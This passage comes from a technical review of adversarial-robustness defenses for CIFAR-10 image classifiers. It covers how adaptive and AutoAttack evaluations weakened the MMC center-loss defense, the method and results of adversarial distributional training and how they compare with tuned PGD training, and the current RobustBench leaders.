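Tramèr and colleagues found that the network's highest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. The distances between the class centers explain these values. Any two of the ten centers have an inner product of −100/9, or about −11.1, so the squared distance between them is 100 + 100 + 22.2 ≈ 222. If the logit of a class is minus the squared distance to its center, an image whose features exactly match the correct center has one logit of 0 and nine of about −222. (Tramèr and colleagues write the logit as the plain distance, but that would give only about −15.) With logits of −222, softmax gives each wrong class a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁶, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

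Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only slightly, from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax. For each wrong class i, they ran an attack that minimized ‖z − μ_i‖², pulling the image's features toward that class's center. They counted the defense as failing if any of these attacks worked. Accuracy fell to under 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

They also wrote that the original paper had not analyzed adaptive attacks and had relied on standard attacks that maximize the cross-entropy. But the paper has a section on adaptive attacks, and its targeted PGD attack minimized ½‖z − μ_t‖² for a target class t, which is the same loss apart from the factor of ½. The reported 24.8% also doesn't look like the result of a cross-entropy attack, since about 86% accuracy remained when Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy on a deeper MMC network. It is unclear why Tramèr and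 colleagues described the evaluation as they did.

The original adaptive attacks still had two weaknesses. The untargeted one, which produced the 24.8%, maximized the distance from the correct center, but a feature point can move away from its own center without getting closer to any other. If it moves from μ_y straight outward to 2μ_y, the loss rises from 0 to 50. The label does not change, because the squared distance is now 100 to the correct center and 544 to every other center.

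The paper's appendix describes a better attack objective, the squared distance to the correct center minus the squared distance to the nearest wrong one. Pang and colleagues recommend it for making the classifier choose a wrong class, but they used it only in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and not in PGD. The MMC loss gave a modest benefit against Carlini–Wagner, where the average perturbation needed was 0.17, compared with 0.07 for ordinary training and more than 0.6 for adversarial training. Croce and Hein later ran PGD with effectively the same objective on the deeper MMC network, and accuracy fell below 2%.

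The targeted attack used the right loss but aimed at one class at a time, and it left 26.6% accuracy. An image that can't be pushed toward "truck" may still be pushed toward "ship," so trying all nine wrong classes is much stronger. The paper's results also suggest that its untargeted attack was weak. At ε = 16/255, the targeted attack left 13.4% accuracy and the untargeted one 17.5%. A good untargeted attack should have done at least as well as the targeted one, because any wrong label counts as a success.

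Pang and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from queries. As they gave it more queries per step, accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then 37%, approaching their white-box results. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real. But SPSA and the white-box attack used the same flawed objective, so their agreement could show that the gradients were usable, but not that the attacks were maximizing the right loss.

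### The MMC loss with adversarial training

Croce and Hein tested two MMC networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The accuracy of a ResNet-110 trained with the MMC loss alone fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00%. The accuracy of a ResNet-32 that combined the MMC loss with adversarial training fell from 55.0% to 43.48%.

The second result is close to the 44.04% of Mądry's model, a much larger network (WideResNet-34-10). This is only weak evidence for the MMC loss, because the MMC network had lower clean accuracy, at 80.89% against 87.14%. Another fairly small network in the same evaluation, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from Wong and others, scored 43.21% without the MMC loss and had a clean accuracy of 83.34%.

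The fairest comparison would use the same network and the same adversarial training, with and without the MMC loss. Pang and colleagues ran this comparison with their own attack and got 55.0% accuracy with the MMC loss and 53.9% without it. That difference of about one point is hard to trust, because AutoAttack lowered the first number by more than eleven points and Croce and Hein did not test the second network. The MMC loss also seems to have kept weakening cross-entropy attacks after adversarial training. AutoAttack's cross-entropy component left the combined model with 57.07% accuracy, while the component with the new loss left it with 43.50%. On Mądry's model, the two results were within half a point of each other.

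## Training against a distribution of attacks

The fourth defense, adversarial distributional training (ADT), builds on adversarial training instead of trying to avoid it. Adversarial training finds one harmful perturbation for each image, while ADT learns a distribution of them and trains on samples from it. ADT was about one to three points more robust than the matching form of adversarial training in the original paper's tests. No published attack seems to break it, but it did worse than training with PGD in the one outside comparison.

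### Learning to resist only one attack

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, worried that a network trained against one attack may resist only that attack. Their clearest example is a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step adversarial examples, which had 93.80% accuracy on clean images and 79.86% under the one-step attack, but 0.12% under 20 steps of PGD. A network trained with feature scattering, a 2019 method, failed less obviously, with 70.85% accuracy under the same PGD attack but 37.45% under an attack that pushes an image's internal features toward those of an image from another class. Dong and colleagues suspected gradient masking in such cases.

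They acknowledge that training with PGD does not have this problem. Their PGD-trained network kept 50.03% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 48.26% under a combination of six attacks, and 49.97% when they used ADT's own search for perturbations as an attack. The two failures are therefore good evidence against training with a weak attack, but weak evidence against training with PGD.

A better argument for ADT is that PGD finds similar perturbations even from different random starting points. When Dong and colleagues attacked an ordinary network on 100 test images, the average distance between the resulting adversarial examples was 1.56 for PGD and 1.95 for samples from an ADT distribution. Training on more varied examples should flatten the loss around each image in more directions, making it harder for an attacker to increase the loss. Dong and colleagues did find that the loss around test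 images was smoother for ADT networks than for PGD-trained ones.

### Why the distribution needs entropy

The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big\}\Big]$$

Here δ is a perturbation, and each image has its own distribution p over the perturbations within the budget. The inner step searches for the p that maximizes the expected loss plus λ times the entropy H(p), which favors a spread-out distribution. The outer step lowers the expected loss under that p.

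Suppose only three perturbations are possible, with losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. If λ = 0, the inner step maximizes the expected loss by giving the first perturbation all the probability, for an expected loss of 2.0. Moving any probability to the second would lower the average, even though its loss is almost as high. The same happens with any number of perturbations, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The distribution collapses to a single point, and ADT becomes ordinary adversarial training.

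With the entropy term, the inner step maximizes Σ pᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss of perturbation i and the probabilities pᵢ add up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one perturbation to another gains nothing, so ℓᵢ − λ(log pᵢ + 1) must be the same for all of them. This gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

At λ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The network now trains on both harmful perturbations and almost never on the mild one, and the expected loss is still 1.97. At λ = 1, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and the expected loss drops to 1.80. For very large λ, each perturbation has a probability of about a third, and the network is training on random noise. In *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Le and colleagues (2022) derive the same exponential weighting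 for a related method in which the perturbations range over the whole budget.

Dong and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0 to 1 and used 0.01 in their main experiments. This value is not directly comparable with those in the example, because a real perturbation changes thousands of pixel values. Raising λ generally made the network more robust, up to a point. Beyond that, robustness fell, which is consistent with the perturbations becoming less harmful.

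They also proved that the network can train in two alternating steps, much as in adversarial training. The first step finds the best distribution, and the second updates the weights using the gradient of the loss under that distribution. The proof assumes that the first step finds the true maximum, but that step can only approximate it, as in adversarial training.

### Three versions and what they cost

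No one can list every perturbation of a real image, so ADT has to search within a family of distributions that can be adjusted by gradient steps. Dong and colleagues tried three such families.

The Gaussian version changes each pixel value by δ = ε·tanh(u), where u comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the change never exceeds the budget ε. For example, with μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, about two thirds of the samples raise the value by between 3.7 and 7.2 levels, out of the 8 allowed. Training adjusts μ and σ for every pixel value of every image in seven gradient steps, with five samples per step. Those five samples make training nearly five times slower than with PGD. The Gaussian version also treats pixels as independent, so it can't cover two very different perturbations without also covering mixtures of them, and those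 mixtures may be harmless.

The generator version uses the same kind of distribution, but a second network, trained alongside the classifier, predicts μ and σ from the image and two gradients of the classifier's loss. What this network learns from one image can carry over to others, so the method doesn't need a separate search for each image, and training is nearly twice as fast as with PGD.

In the implicit version, the generator also receives 64 random numbers and outputs a perturbation directly. The distribution can then take more complicated shapes, but there is no formula for its entropy. Another network is therefore trained to recover the random numbers from the perturbation. This is possible only if different numbers lead to different perturbations, so rewarding accurate recovery keeps the perturbations varied. This version is also nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

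Speeding up the attack may weaken it. An ordinary network kept 9–10% accuracy against the two generators, but none against PGD or the Gaussian version. Against adversarially trained networks, all four attacks were about equally strong.

### Results in the original paper

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all six attacks: the one-step method, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, PGD with momentum, PGD with a loss based on logit differences, and the feature attack.

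| Training | No attack | One step | PGD, 20 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.81 | 12.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One-step attack | 93.80 | 79.86 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 77.40 | 70.85 | 37.40 |
| PGD | 86.91 | 58.30 | 50.03 | 48.26 |
| ADT, Gaussian | 86.89 | 60.41 | 52.18 | 50.56 |
| ADT, generator | 87.82 | 62.42 | 51.95 | 50.04 |
| ADT, implicit | 88.00 | 64.89 | 52.28 | 49.81 |

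The Gaussian version beat PGD training by 2.3 points. The generator version's lead was half a point smaller, but it was faster and more accurate on clean images, so it looks like the most practical of the three. The extra flexibility of the implicit version did not make the network more robust. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (27.13% against 24.49%), and on photographs of house numbers with half the budget (75.55% against 73.38%).

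The usual checks for gradient masking found no clear sign of it. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the Gaussian version's accuracy by only half a point. Accuracy was 56.27% under the query attack SPSA, higher than under the white-box attacks, and transfer attacks were also weaker than the white-box ones. ADT adds nothing to the classifier after training, so an attacker faces an ordinary network with no denoiser or rounding step to bypass.

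### Is the gain larger than a difference in tuning?

Dong and colleagues also combined ADT with better baselines. One was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and others introduced in 2019. Its loss adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to β times the largest change in the predicted probabilities that a perturbation can cause. A higher β favors robustness over clean accuracy. At β = 6, TRADES kept 52.64% accuracy under all six attacks. Adding the Gaussian version of ADT raised this to 54.21% and also slightly raised clean accuracy.

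The other baseline was PGD training as tuned by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in 2020. They stopped training early, before the network overfitted to the adversarial examples in its training set, and chose a better setting for weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Under 100 steps of PGD, this baseline scored 54.20% and the Gaussian version of ADT, trained with the same settings, scored 55.01%. The generator and implicit versions gained even less, scoring 54.58% and 54.43%.

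A lead of 0.81 points is 81 of the 10,000 test images. Each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point from the random choice of test images, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Results also vary between training runs of the same method, and the paper doesn't report how much.

Tuning can change the result by more than ADT does. The PGD baseline scored 49.40% under 100 steps in the first set of experiments, so the new settings and a deeper network together added 4.8 points. Results also differ when other people train the same method. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) retrained two standard methods on a WideResNet-34-10 and measured 46.26% for PGD training and 51.75% for TRADES under AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks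 by AutoAttack results, lists 44.04% and 53.08% for the original models with the same architecture. These differences of 2.2 and 1.3 points, in opposite directions, are about as large as the gains from ADT.

All three versions of ADT beat the matching baseline in all these comparisons, on three image datasets with the settings held fixed, so ADT probably helps a little. But the gain shrank to less than a point against the best-tuned PGD baseline, and someone choosing a method in 2020 would have had more to gain from copying Rice, Wong and Kolter's settings.

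### Outside tests

The ADT paper reports no AutoAttack results, and RobustBench lists the center loss combined with adversarial training but not ADT. The only outside AutoAttack figures seem to be those of Phan and colleagues, who used ADT as a baseline for their own method. They tested ResNet-18 networks, which are much smaller than the ones Dong and colleagues used, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PGD training scored 49.00%, the Gaussian version of ADT 45.80% and the generator version 44.50%.

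This reverses the original ranking, but AutoAttack is probably not the reason. Under 200 steps of plain PGD, the Gaussian version was already 6.4 points behind PGD training, whereas Dong and colleagues had found it ahead under a very similar attack. The networks must have been different, perhaps because Phan and colleagues used a smaller architecture or training settings that suited ADT less well. They mark their PGD and TRADES results as copied or reproduced but do not say where the ADT results come from. One of the ADT results also looks odd, because the Gaussian version has 45.80% under both PGD and AutoAttack, while the AutoAttack figure is lower in every other row that reports both.

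Even these low figures suggest that ADT's robustness is real. ADT kept about 45% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the diverse ensemble and the center loss on its own fell to zero. The original evaluation was also fairly strong. Two networks that Dong and colleagues tested with their six attacks were also tested with AutoAttack, which gave only slightly lower accuracy: 44.04% instead of 44.89% for Mądry's released model, and 36.64% instead of 37.40% for the feature scattering model. If ADT networks behaved the same way, they would lose about one percentage point.

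It is unknown whether ADT beats equally well-tuned PGD training under AutoAttack, or how it would do against an attack designed for it. The lack of a published break is weak evidence of robustness, since few people may have tried. Researchers have continued to develop the general idea. For example, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes its method as close to ADT, but controls the distribution with Wasserstein distances instead of entropy. These distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

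### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 today

The network with the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. Brian Bartoldson and others published it in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. It is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16, which is very large for CIFAR-10. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

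The second-ranked model is the same network with an extra operation that simplifies its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would have been the record, but an attack that used an approximate gradient for the extra operation lowered that to 73.10%.

Most of the progress since 2020 has come from more data and larger networks. Researchers first collected additional images and then began generating them with diffusion models, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Training* (2024). On RobustBench, one paper from October 2020 has two WideResNet-70-16 entries. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone scores 57.14%, and the one trained with extra images scores 65.87%. By 2023, the same architecture had reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images. The best entry without extra or synthetic images, from 2024, scores 58.09%, less than five points above Rice,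 Wong and Kolter's 53.42% from 2020.
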